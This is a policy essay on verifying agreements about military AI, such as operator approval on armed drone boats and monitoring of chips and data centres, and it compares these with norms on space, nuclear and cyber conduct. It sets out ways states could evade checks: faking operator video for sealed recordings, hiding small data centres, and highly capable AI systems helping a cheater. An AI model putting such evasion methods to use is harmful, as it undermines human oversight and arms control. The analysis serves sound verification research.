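A treaty could make the consequences of cheating more serious, but China would still have to detect any cheating on the American boats. If the boats required an operator's approval before every shot, as promised, and a software update removed that step two years later, they would look the same from the outside.

Verification has four stages: declaration, monitoring, judgement and response. The United States first declares to China how many armed boats it has, where it keeps them, and that every shot needs approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also starts from declarations, which give the checker something definite to compare with the evidence. China then monitors the boats and judges whether what it has seen is a breach, a fault or neither. It then responds, perhaps by asking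 for an explanation or by dropping its own approval step.

For nuclear materials, the International Atomic Energy Agency gathers and judges the evidence, then refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. No such agency exists for military AI, so China, for example, would have to judge a rival's conduct itself, and other governments might not believe its verdict.

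### What each kind of evidence would show

| Evidence | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | How many boats there are, how big they are and where they are based | The same |
| Hardware inspection | Guns, sensors, computers and a radio link to an operator | The same |
| Code inspection | An approval step, if inspectors see the software the boat really runs | No approval step, unless the navy has put the old version back for the visit |
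| Operating logs | An operator's command before every shot | Shots without a command, if the logs are complete and genuine |

The navy can reinstall the old code before an inspection but can't undo a shot it has fired, so only the logs would hold a lasting record of the breach.

Inspections have exposed hidden differences in hardware. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that they did it by measuring neutrons, because the warheads differed. Two boats that differ by a few lines of code emit no comparable signal. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, add that researchers cannot yet explain how a neural network works internally well enough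 to convince all the experts.

The approval step may be easier to find, since it is probably ordinary code rather than part of a neural network. But what inspectors find can quickly go out of date because, as CNAS points out, a state could change its software as soon as they left, far faster than it could build missiles. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option.

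Inspectors could leave behind a device that alerts them whenever the software changes, but navies change software for many reasons. If a boat gets an update every month, and one update in ten years removes the approval step, 119 of its 120 alerts will be false alarms. CNAS warns that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could look like a breach, when a mistake would be most dangerous. A proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would tie each weapon's entry on a registry to the exact state of its software, and an unauthorised update could cancel the registration. This would identify unauthorised updates, but somebody would still have to examine every authorised one.

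CNAS also mentions putting the essential code into memory that nobody can rewrite. A software update could not then remove the approval step. To remove it, the navy would have to replace a chip in every boat, which inspectors might notice. The navy would also have to replace the chips to fix a mistake in that code.

### What inspectors would learn besides

Navies might reject even an inspection that worked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches. Monitoring must be likely enough to discover cheating to deter it. It must also reveal too little new information for the watching state to gain by attacking or building up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the watched state can safely allow, the two states cannot make a deal.

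To use invented numbers for the boats, suppose that China needs at least a 33% chance of catching a breach, the figure for a large prize in calm times, and that the United States will accept an inspection only if it would help China disable no more than 10% of the fleet in a war. Inspecting the hulls would be safe but would not catch any breaches. Unlimited access to the code might catch 60% of breaches but show Chinese engineers how to fool 40% of the boats, so the United States would refuse it. A method that caught 40% of breaches and exposed 5% of the boats would satisfy both sides. Designers of verification therefore need to look for evidence of the specific breach that reveals little else.

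In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring gave away no military secrets, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the watched state could safely allow as much monitoring as necessary.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

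Baker and colleagues note that, at the judgement stage, a checker could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is violating the agreement, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This rule stops a cheater from escaping a finding by refusing access. However, the presumption would have been wrong about Iraq after 1996. If the US Navy refused to hand over a boat's logs, China could not tell whether the navy was hiding a missing approval or the range of its sensors.

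Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* which technologies make this trade-off worst. They look at how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and what they see reveals more about things they aren't there to inspect when the technology is widespread.

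Long-range rockets became easier to control once their military and civilian uses were easier to distinguish. In 1964 Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections before they would freeze missile numbers, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch sites. American analysts could tell them apart from above, which helped make the missile agreements of the 1970s possible without inspections. Civilian nuclear enrichment plants can also make material for bombs, but states have let inspectors in because the visits reveal little about other military technology, such as tanks or aircraft.

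Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They studied 24 technologies and placed modern drones and cyber weapons in this zone. They expect AI to fall there too, and describe the obstacles to controlling it as insurmountable.

Their argument needs some adjusting for the drone boat. An armed boat is easy to tell from a civilian one, so the hard distinction is between a permitted military boat and a forbidden one. The problem of disclosure carries over more directly, because a navy may use the same target-recognition software in its boats, aircraft and missiles, and an inspector who reads the software for one would learn how it works in all of them. Both problems are worse for decision-support systems, because the model that recommends targets may be a commercial one that also drafts office emails.

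Vaynman and Volpe also hold monitoring methods constant to isolate the effect of the technology. Their dead zone is therefore a prediction about the kinds of inspection states have already used. It does not rule out a new method that reveals less, which Gubrud and Altmann set out to design.

### Sealed records of human control

Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists in a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, gave up on proving in advance that a weapon could not attack by itself. They proposed to check afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. For a drone boat, their scheme would work roughly like this:

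1. An operator selects a target and orders the boat to fire, using a physical key that carries a personal code.
2. The console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The navy keeps this recording.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, turns the recording into a short code called a hash and stores it with the time. If anyone later alters a single bit of the recording, it will no longer produce the same hash.
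4. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the boat, which also notes for itself when the gun fires.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes from time to time. Later they can ask for the recording of a particular attack and check that it still produces the stored hash.

After the secret update, the glass box on the boat would record a shot with no matching earlier command. The inspectors would not need to see the targeting software, and nobody can reconstruct the recordings from the hashes, so the scheme reveals far less than a code inspection would.

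Inspectors could also examine only a sample of the attacks. Suppose the boats carry out 200 attacks in a war, ten of them without approval, and the inspectors ask for 20 recordings picked at random. They would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. They could do better by choosing suspicious cases. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

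The weakest point is that a hash proves only that nobody has changed the recording since the glass box sealed it. A navy could write software that issues the command itself and feeds the recorder a fake video of hands. The software would have to do this live for every attack, and enough people would probably know about it for one of them to talk, but generating convincing video is no longer hard. A navy could also leave some boats off the register.

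Even a genuine command does not prove that the operator thought about it. An operator who approves fifty targets in a minute still leaves fifty valid records. Gubrud and Altmann therefore want rules for the console, such as requiring one deliberate action to select a target and another to attack it. They would also require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could use the recordings to check what was on the screen, but not what the operator was thinking.

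The evidence would also come late. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the recordings no longer help the enemy. That may be soon enough to deter a government that expects to deal with its rival for years, but it is too late for an officer off Luzon who has to decide immediately whether a boat is acting under orders. An explosive boat that destroys itself in the attack would have to send its data to the console before impact, and jamming might stop the data from arriving.

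The parts of the scheme already exist. Armed forces record their remote-controlled attacks, and the hashing software is widely used. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons. But the scheme was still a concept in 2024, eleven years after he and Gubrud proposed it. Altmann wrote that engineers had yet to develop and test it, or to study systematically how a state might cheat.

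A more ambitious device would block a forbidden attack instead of recording it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adapting secure hardware, originally designed for AI chips, to military systems. If the hardware only verifies, a state can switch off the verification at any moment and break its commitment, though the arrangement might still hold if the other side could do the same in return. If the hardware enforces the rule, a boat could not fire without approval, whereas no inspection can guarantee future behavior. But an admiral would have to trust, in the middle of a war, hardware that the enemy's engineers had helped to check. The rule would also have to be one that a machine can apply, such as "no shot without a signed command" rather than "appropriate levels of human judgment".

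### Chips, data centres and training runs

Most of the recent technical work concerns the training of the most capable AI models, which developers do by running thousands of specialised chips for months. Training takes buildings, electricity and staff, so it leaves physical traces that a software update does not. Baker and colleagues, several of them at the RAND Corporation, found six largely independent ways to check what such chips are doing without stealing the models. These appear in the first five rows of the table below. The sixth row draws on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and the last on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

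| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and data a chip has used | Some features are common, but their use for verification needs more research | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Engineers still have to build and test suitable devices | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
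| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain unsolved | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Breaches that employees know about | Could start soon | Loyal employees may keep quiet or lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, plans and conversations | In use already | Hard for anyone else to confirm |
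| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Available now | Takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Satellite searches | Undeclared data centres | Available now for large sites | Misses small ones |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a schematic design for a gateway device that would record everything passing between a data centre and the outside world, for both sides to examine later. Someone would still have to work out from the records whether the state had kept the rules. The most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant watch for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to a judgement quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

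Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre can be before a rival can no longer detect it. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. At 100 chips, the data centre fits into a 12-metre container.

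These figures apply only if nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public sources, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle track each new one from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to track, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million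 unaccounted for.

None of this would detect the update to the drone boat, because a programmer could remove the approval step on a laptop, without a training run. Even the boat's image classifier may be small enough to train on a few chips. Baker and colleagues studied only large-scale computing, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

Monitoring data centres is more relevant to decision-support systems built on the largest models. Two governments could agree, for instance, to test every such model for dangerous errors before their armed forces used it, or to keep certain weapons data out of its training. If the methods in the table worked properly, each government might be able to confirm that the other had complied. Once the model was in use at a headquarters, cable taps could perhaps show which version was running and how often, but not how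 long an analyst had spent checking a target it recommended.

### Checks that need no treaty

Governments can collect some of this evidence without a legal right to it. The US Navy could invite Chinese officers to watch an operator refuse permission to fire and see that the boat does not fire. That would prove that the boat can wait for a person's permission, but not that it always does, because the navy would choose the boat, the day and the software. States can also agree to inspections without a treaty, as the Vienna Document shows.

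A shared test range would reveal more, because foreign engineers could set the tests. They could jam the radio at a difficult moment and see whether the boat acted without permission. But they would also learn the range at which its sensors could detect a hull, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Allies might accept that, but rivals probably would not for their best boats. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) suggested a neutral international research centre for AI, similar to the physics laboratory CERN. Such a centre could test glass boxes on unarmed boats that belonged to no navy.

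The glass boxes do not need a treaty either. Altmann suggests that, as a confidence-building measure, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was genuine. This could help an honest navy refute the charge that it had let a boat fire by itself. A navy that planned to remove the approval step would find it awkward to join the arrangement or to leave it later.

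A government can use its own satellites, ships and listening posts without the other state's cooperation. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that national intelligence should reveal any prohibited activity big enough to be a serious strategic threat. An armed force would be unlikely to rely in war on fully autonomous boats it had never tested, and large tests are hard to hide. This argument works best under a general ban. Without one, states are free to test autonomous boats openly, so China could watch a test off California without learning whether the boats near Luzon still needed human approval.

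Radio signals may be a better clue. A boat that needs approval to fire has to communicate with its operator, so one that keeps firing while its links are jammed is probably doing so without approval. A careful cheater could send meaningless traffic to imitate an operator, and an honest navy might use a narrow satellite beam that China could not detect. Still, China could gather such evidence in every encounter without anyone's permission.

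Journalists and researchers can also help by comparing videos of an attack, interviewing witnesses and examining wreckage. If forty boats strike forty separate ships within ten seconds, people will ask whether each boat had a human operator. Gubrud and Altmann point to the campaigners' monitor on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments have come to treat as the landmine treaty's de facto verification system. However, a mine leaves physical evidence that a missing human approval does not, and boats usually meet far from witnesses. Many navies would also claim an exception for defence against fast attacks, which Gubrud and Altmann themselves would allow in narrow cases, so a suspiciously quick shot could be within the rules.

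### Impossible, or only unfunded?

Altmann quotes an American government commission on AI as saying that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". The commission also urged the government to look for technical means of verification, so it evidently did not think the problem was permanent. Altmann says verification is possible and that the main thing missing is political will.

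People who disagree about verification are partly talking about different tasks. Nobody has a convincing way to prove that a boat's software will still contain the human approval step next week, and more money for code inspections would not produce one. Checking after an attack whether a person ordered it looks feasible and cheap, but remains untested. For large training runs, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but warned that the hardware methods would probably be easy to circumvent until engineers had made substantial progress. They say this work still lacks funding, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the devices, among other things. Nuclear verification has had decades of such work, while large-scale AI has attracted intense attention from governments only since 2023.

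But money does not remove the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspections as negligible compared with the cost of arming, and the superpowers of 1964 could have afforded inspectors. Research helps when it produces methods that reveal less, as the hashes do. It may also have to keep pace with advances in AI. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that can withstand highly capable AI systems working for a cheater.

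A small experiment between two friendly navies would settle part of the argument. Altmann suggests following projects such as the one in which Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads. The navies could fit glass boxes to a few unarmed boats, and each could spend six months trying to make a boat simulate firing without an operator and without the other navy noticing.

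## The record of norms on conduct that others can see

States can detect some military actions without inspections. Radars pick up the wreckage when a country blows up a satellite, seismometers record nuclear explosions thousands of kilometres away, and satellite photographs show armies gathering at a border. Governments have made non-binding promises about all three. If a rule can work because other states see the breaches, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement suggests, these promises should have a good record.

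### The pledge not to blow up satellites

On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own defunct satellites, Cosmos 1408. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021), published the same day, reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Seven people aboard the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules.

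Five months later the United States promised not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies from Earth to its target, whereas other anti-satellite weapons are stationed in orbit. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". This was fair, because debris from a test can stay in orbit for decades as evidence of a breach. More than 2,500 pieces of a satellite that China destroyed in 2007 were still in orbit 18 years later.

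The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* counted 37 other countries that had made the same pledge by January 2025. The total had already reached 37 by October 2023, including every member of the European Union, according to the foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments*.

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment. SpaceNews reports that Russia and China voted against and India abstained. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have carried out such tests, so three of the four countries whose conduct the commitment was meant to change have not made it.

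No country appears to have carried out a destructive direct-ascent test since Russia's in 2021. This is weaker evidence for the pledge than it seems, because such tests were always rare. The Arms Control Association's article counts 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds between 1968 and early 2022, or about 0.3 a year. If they came at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 4.6 years since the pledge would be

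e^(−0.3 × 4.6) ≈ 0.25.

So there was about a one in four chance of a gap this long even if the pledge had no effect. The Arms Control Association's *Breaking the Impasse Over Security in Space* describes another pause in anti-satellite tests, which lasted a decade at the end of the Cold War before testing resumed and China joined in from 2005.

Russia and China have held back from destructive anti-satellite tests since 2021 without making the pledge, which suggests that something else restrains them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that the tests are of little military use. A satellite follows a predictable path, so it is easier to hit than an incoming warhead, and a country can check its missiles in missile-defence tests or simulations. The debris threatens the tester's own satellites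 and those of friendly countries. Everyone also knows which country ran the test, which invites political isolation. The risk of isolation exists with or without a pledge, though the pledge and the UN vote may have raised it.

The United States gave up little by pledging not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It last destroyed one in 2008, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that it had not stated any intention since the Cold War to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The pledge still allows it to develop such weapons and fire them at simulated targets. The Secure World Foundation adds that it could still use one in a war. A Chinese planner can therefore infer from the pledge that the United States will probably not create a debris cloud in peacetime, but cannot rule out that American missiles could hit Chinese satellites.

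Even that inference depends on a promise that an American president can drop. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (2026) found no bill since 2022 that would make the pledge law. In July 2026 the United States put seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space to a UN working group, and none mentioned the pledge. *Golden Dome* could not establish whether officials wanted to keep the option of testing or had forgotten about the idea. Congress had already legislated on such tests in 1985, when it barred American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them.

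Writing this rule into law would be unusually easy because it doesn't require a definition of a space weapon. As the Lowy Institute points out, a satellite that can repair another can also disable it, whereas a missile test that destroys something in orbit is unmistakable. The wider UN talks lack this advantage, and *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes decades of deadlock over which weapons to prohibit and how to verify a ban. Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, while the United States prefers voluntary rules on behaviour. In the Lowy author's view, each side offers binding rules only where it would lose little.

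### A weapon test that left no wreckage

In late October 2026, China tested a weapon in orbit. The public learned of it only on 1 December, when Reuters reported it, citing anonymous sources, and the Pentagon confirmed it, according to the Associated Press's *Pentagon says China recently tested a space weapon* (2026). Russia's 2021 test became public within a day.

The Chinese weapon could reportedly attack another satellite with a missile or projectile, but the test left no dangerous debris. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, note that a weapon can launch a projectile without hitting anything, and that exactly what China tested is unclear. China has not made the 2022 pledge, which would not have covered this test anyway because the weapon was already in orbit and apparently destroyed nothing.

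The United States had said in September that it had weapons in orbit too. Asked about the Chinese test, Trump replied that "we test weapons in space". Both countries can threaten each other's satellites without breaking the rule against blowing them up. The pledge may not have caused the shift to such weapons, since both countries had other reasons to avoid debris. But the shift limits how predictable the pledge can make states. Governments can forecast fairly well that nobody will blow up a satellite next month, and know much less about how, in a crisis, countries would use the weapons already in orbit.

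The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) finds that armies at war have likewise used only non-destructive means, such as jamming, against space systems. Victims of jamming often have to work out who is responsible, whereas there is little doubt about who launched a missile.

### The moratoria on nuclear test explosions

Eight countries have carried out 2,055 nuclear tests since 1945, according to Arms Control Association figures reported by RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster. Fewer than a dozen of these took place after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The average fell from about 40 a year to less than one every two years.

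The nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine whose ratification is missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023. For the three largest nuclear powers, restraint on testing therefore depends mainly on national moratoria, which a government can end by changing its policy. The American moratorium dates from 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused it.

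CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the monitoring network, says that over 90% of the treaty's 337 facilities are operating. They detect shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and test the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. Countries host these facilities and share the data although the treaty does not yet bind them to do so. But inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

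Floyd (2026) writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Robert Floyd heads the organisation, so he has an interest in the network's reputation, but its record supports him. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, the only ones any country has declared this century. The norm did not stop North Korea from testing, but North Korea could not test in secret.

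On 14 January 2026 the world had gone eight years, four months and 11 days without a known nuclear test, the longest such period since the first test in 1945. Spaulding (2026) warned in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that remarks by the Trump administration were putting this record at risk. It appears to have held until early December.

The moratoria are not the only reason for this restraint. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the United States has more nuclear test data than any other country and can maintain its weapons without new tests. The United States also gains when countries with less data cannot test. Russia is in a similar position, since the two countries carried out 1,745 of the 2,055 tests. Six other countries, including China, carried out the remaining 310, so China would probably learn more from a new test than either the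 United States or Russia. If China has refrained from testing, that is better evidence for the norm than American restraint is.

### Suspected tests below the threshold

According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, the United States accused China of carrying out a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. The United States said China hid the test by "decoupling", which means muffling the shock wave, usually by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. China called the allegations "outright lies". The Commission also reports that Floyd said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time.

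Floyd's statement does not settle the matter. If a cavity reduced the signal to a tenth of its normal strength, an explosion of 2,000 tons would look like one of 200 tons, which is below the network's threshold. But other governments cannot use the network's data to check a claim that China hid a test well enough to escape detection, so they have to rely on whatever evidence the United States shows them. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, so a state can break it with an explosion too small for others to notice.

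This gap matters more when governments threaten to respond in kind. European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation* reports that Trump accused China and Russia of testing at the end of 2025 and wanted the United States to respond with its own tests. Russia said it would resume testing only if the United States did so first. That promise is quite informative about large explosions, since everyone would know who had gone first, but much less so about small ones. If the United States conducted a test that it called a response to a suspected Chinese one, Russia could still consider the American test the first.

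The network has made the moratoria more robust, because a government that accuses a rival of a large secret test has to explain why nobody else detected it. When tests are too small for the network to detect, other states cannot check whether a government is following the voluntary norm, just as they could not check a promise about drone-boat software.

### The Vienna Document before 2022

The Vienna Document is a political commitment under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe tell each other about their forces and exercises and let foreign officers check the information. It covers the forces of states from Vancouver to Vladivostok, although its inspections apply mainly in Europe.

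An earlier edition of the Vienna Document, published by the European history archive CVCE (2005), requires each state to report its forces to the others by 15 December every year, down to brigades and regiments. The more units a state reports, the more evaluation visits it must accept from officers checking the data. States can also demand inspections of areas where they want to see what troops are doing. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* gives a quota of three inspections on a state's territory.

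Under the 2011 edition, a state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, and must invite foreign observers if there are at least 13,000. The thresholds are lower for some landings from the sea or air, and numbers of tanks and guns can also trigger these duties. States must also provide a calendar of the coming year's exercises by 15 November.

These rules let a neighbour tell a routine exercise from preparations for an attack. If Poland knows six weeks ahead that 15,000 Russian troops will train near Pskov for ten days, it does not need to panic when they arrive, but it should worry if they stay longer.

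Russia found several ways around them.

| What the Document provides | How Russia avoided it |
|---|---|
| 42 days' notice of large exercises | It held "snap" exercises, which need notice only when the troops start moving |
| Observers at the largest exercises | It reported fewer troops than took part |
| Explanations of unusual military activity | It ignored a Ukrainian request in 2021 and said it was not obliged to answer |
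| Inspections and evaluation visits | It stopped accepting them in early 2022, citing COVID-19 |
| Yearly exchange of data | It refused to take part in the exchange by early 2023 |

The exception for snap exercises has a legitimate purpose. SIPRI explains that armies use these exercises to test whether troops can respond at short notice, which would be hard with 42 days' warning. But the exception also meant that Russia could assemble a large force without warning and stay within the rules. War on the Rocks describes large Russian snap exercises and says Russia consistently under-reported troop numbers to keep foreign observers away. States can count tents in a satellite image, but even after the exercise ends they may still disagree about whether the tents held 12,000 or 20,000 people.

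### Before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Other states tried to use the Document when Russian troops gathered near Ukraine in April 2021, and again that December. According to the Arms Control Association, one state can ask another to explain unusual activity and then call a meeting of all participants. The Armenian news site Mamul.am reports that Russia ignored Ukraine's request and then closed its territory to visits early in 2022.

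Russia also sent troops to Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve 2022. The National Interest's *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document* reports that Russian officials denied exceeding the Document's limits. On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

The Document might have helped others foresee the invasion, even though it did not prevent it. A state that planned only an exercise could easily have calmed its neighbours by answering their questions and letting inspectors in, so Russia's refusals should have made an attack look more likely. But the refusals were an imperfect guide, because the build-up of April 2021 had caused similar alarm and no invasion followed that spring.

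Governments could see most of the troops through satellites and other intelligence, without the Document, but they could not tell whether Putin would order an attack. That was the hardest question, and it was about policy, whereas the Document's rules covered the level of military activity.

Most other participants kept exchanging data. Mamul.am, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that 50 countries had sent their data by February 2023, four of them late. The Document therefore still makes many European armies easier to predict, though chiefly those whose neighbours had little to fear from them. SIPRI notes that participants should reissue the Document every five years but have not updated it since 2011.

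The binding Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did no better with Russia. It limited tanks, artillery and aircraft and gave its members a legal right to inspect each other. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and halted compliance entirely in 2015, years before it stopped accepting visits under the voluntary Document. The treaty required more of its members, so the comparison is not exact, but a legal obligation evidently did not make Russia keep admitting inspectors once its government wanted them out.

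### Which military uses of AI are this visible

In all these cases, outsiders could see an event but not the plan behind it. States that wanted more freedom could act just outside the visible rule by putting a weapon in orbit, keeping an explosion small or calling an exercise at short notice. A norm on military AI would probably have the same strengths and gaps. The table sorts some possible rules by what another state could see without the watched state's help.

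| Possible rule | What others could see | What could escape them | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed boats stay 500 metres from crewed ships | A boat that comes closer | Whether anyone ordered it to | Anti-satellite tests |
| No armed uncrewed boats in an agreed area | Boats that patrols or satellites find there | Weapons hidden inside a hull | Anti-satellite tests, less reliably |
| Notice of large exercises with uncrewed craft | The place, the dates and many of the craft | Whether the craft act on their own | Vienna Document |
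| Notice of very large AI data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Smaller sites and what the chips are doing | Nuclear tests, with a threshold |
| A person approves every shot | The shot | The approval | None |
| Careful testing before deployment | Some sea trials | The results, and any tests the navy skipped | None |

If a rule about movements is badly worded, whether a state has broken it can still depend on whether software was in control. Under a rule that *autonomous* boats must keep 500 metres from crewed ships, a navy could claim that somebody was steering its boat remotely. A rule for all uncrewed boats closes that loophole, just as the anti-satellite pledge avoids having to define a space weapon. Navies would have to accept the same limit on remotely piloted boats, and some would object.

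Thresholds need similar care. If states promised to give notice of any exercise with at least 50 uncrewed boats, a navy could avoid giving notice by holding two exercises with 49 each. Counting all the boats within a certain area over a fortnight would make that harder. The norm could still allow snap exercises but limit how many a state may hold each year, since an unlimited exception would bring back the problem that Russia exposed.

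Attribution will often be harder than it was in space, because a drone boat's markings do not prove who controls it. States could reduce this problem by exchanging lists of their uncrewed vessels, with photographs and radio identifiers, much as participants in the Vienna Document exchange lists of units. If a listed boat rammed a ship, the victim's government would know which state to contact, though the lists would not help it identify who controlled an unlisted boat.

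Coastal states could also follow the model of the nuclear test network in the waters off Luzon by pooling radar tracks, radio recordings and video of encounters with uncrewed boats. They wouldn't need permission from Beijing or Washington. Several countries' records of the same encounter would be harder to dismiss than one navy's edited clip. The records could establish how close a boat came and perhaps who fired first, but the officer on watch would still have to guess what the boat was programmed to do next.

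## The record of norms on conduct that can be hidden

Governments have also made promises about things that other states mostly cannot see, such as what their hackers do in foreign networks or how many warheads they keep in bunkers. A promise about a drone boat's software would be similarly hard to observe. Such promises have a mixed record, and outsiders have often needed years to find out whether they were kept.

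### The UN norms on cyberspace

In 2015, after more than a decade of talks, government experts agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. A first group of experts had failed in 2004 because of American opposition, according to *UN Norms*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Savage's *2015 GGE Norms* lists the 20 countries in the 2015 group, including the United States, Russia and China, and reproduces the agreed text, which calls the norms "voluntary, non-binding".

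Under the norm on critical infrastructure, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages systems such as power grids or stops them from serving the public. The United States had pushed for this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. But the norm applies only to activity that already breaches a state's obligations under international law. A government that attacked a power station supplying an enemy's army could argue that the law of war allowed the attack.

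On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly then adopted a resolution calling on all members to be guided by the experts' report (summarised in Digital Watch's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*). The same day, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours.

Ukraine quickly blamed Russia, but the United States brought no charges until October 2020, when it indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and several others. Other governments assigned blame faster after later attacks. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and by February 2018 the United States, Britain and several other countries had blamed the Russian military. On 24 February 2022, about an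 hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia on 10 May. Russia has denied carrying out such attacks.

Defenders argue that the norms make joint condemnation easier because governments can cite a standard the accused state has accepted. The European Union did so in May 2022, when it pointed out that Russia was among the UN members that had set these expectations. Hurel, in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, takes the UN process seriously but concedes that sceptics are right to ask how it can help produce concrete responses.

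It is hard to tell how much the norms contributed to the faster accusations. Three attacks are too few to establish a trend, investigators had become more experienced, and European governments hardly needed a UN text to condemn Russia in the spring of 2022. Condemnation also did not stop the attacks. By then, what had happened to Ukraine since 2015 was a better guide to Russian conduct than the norms were.

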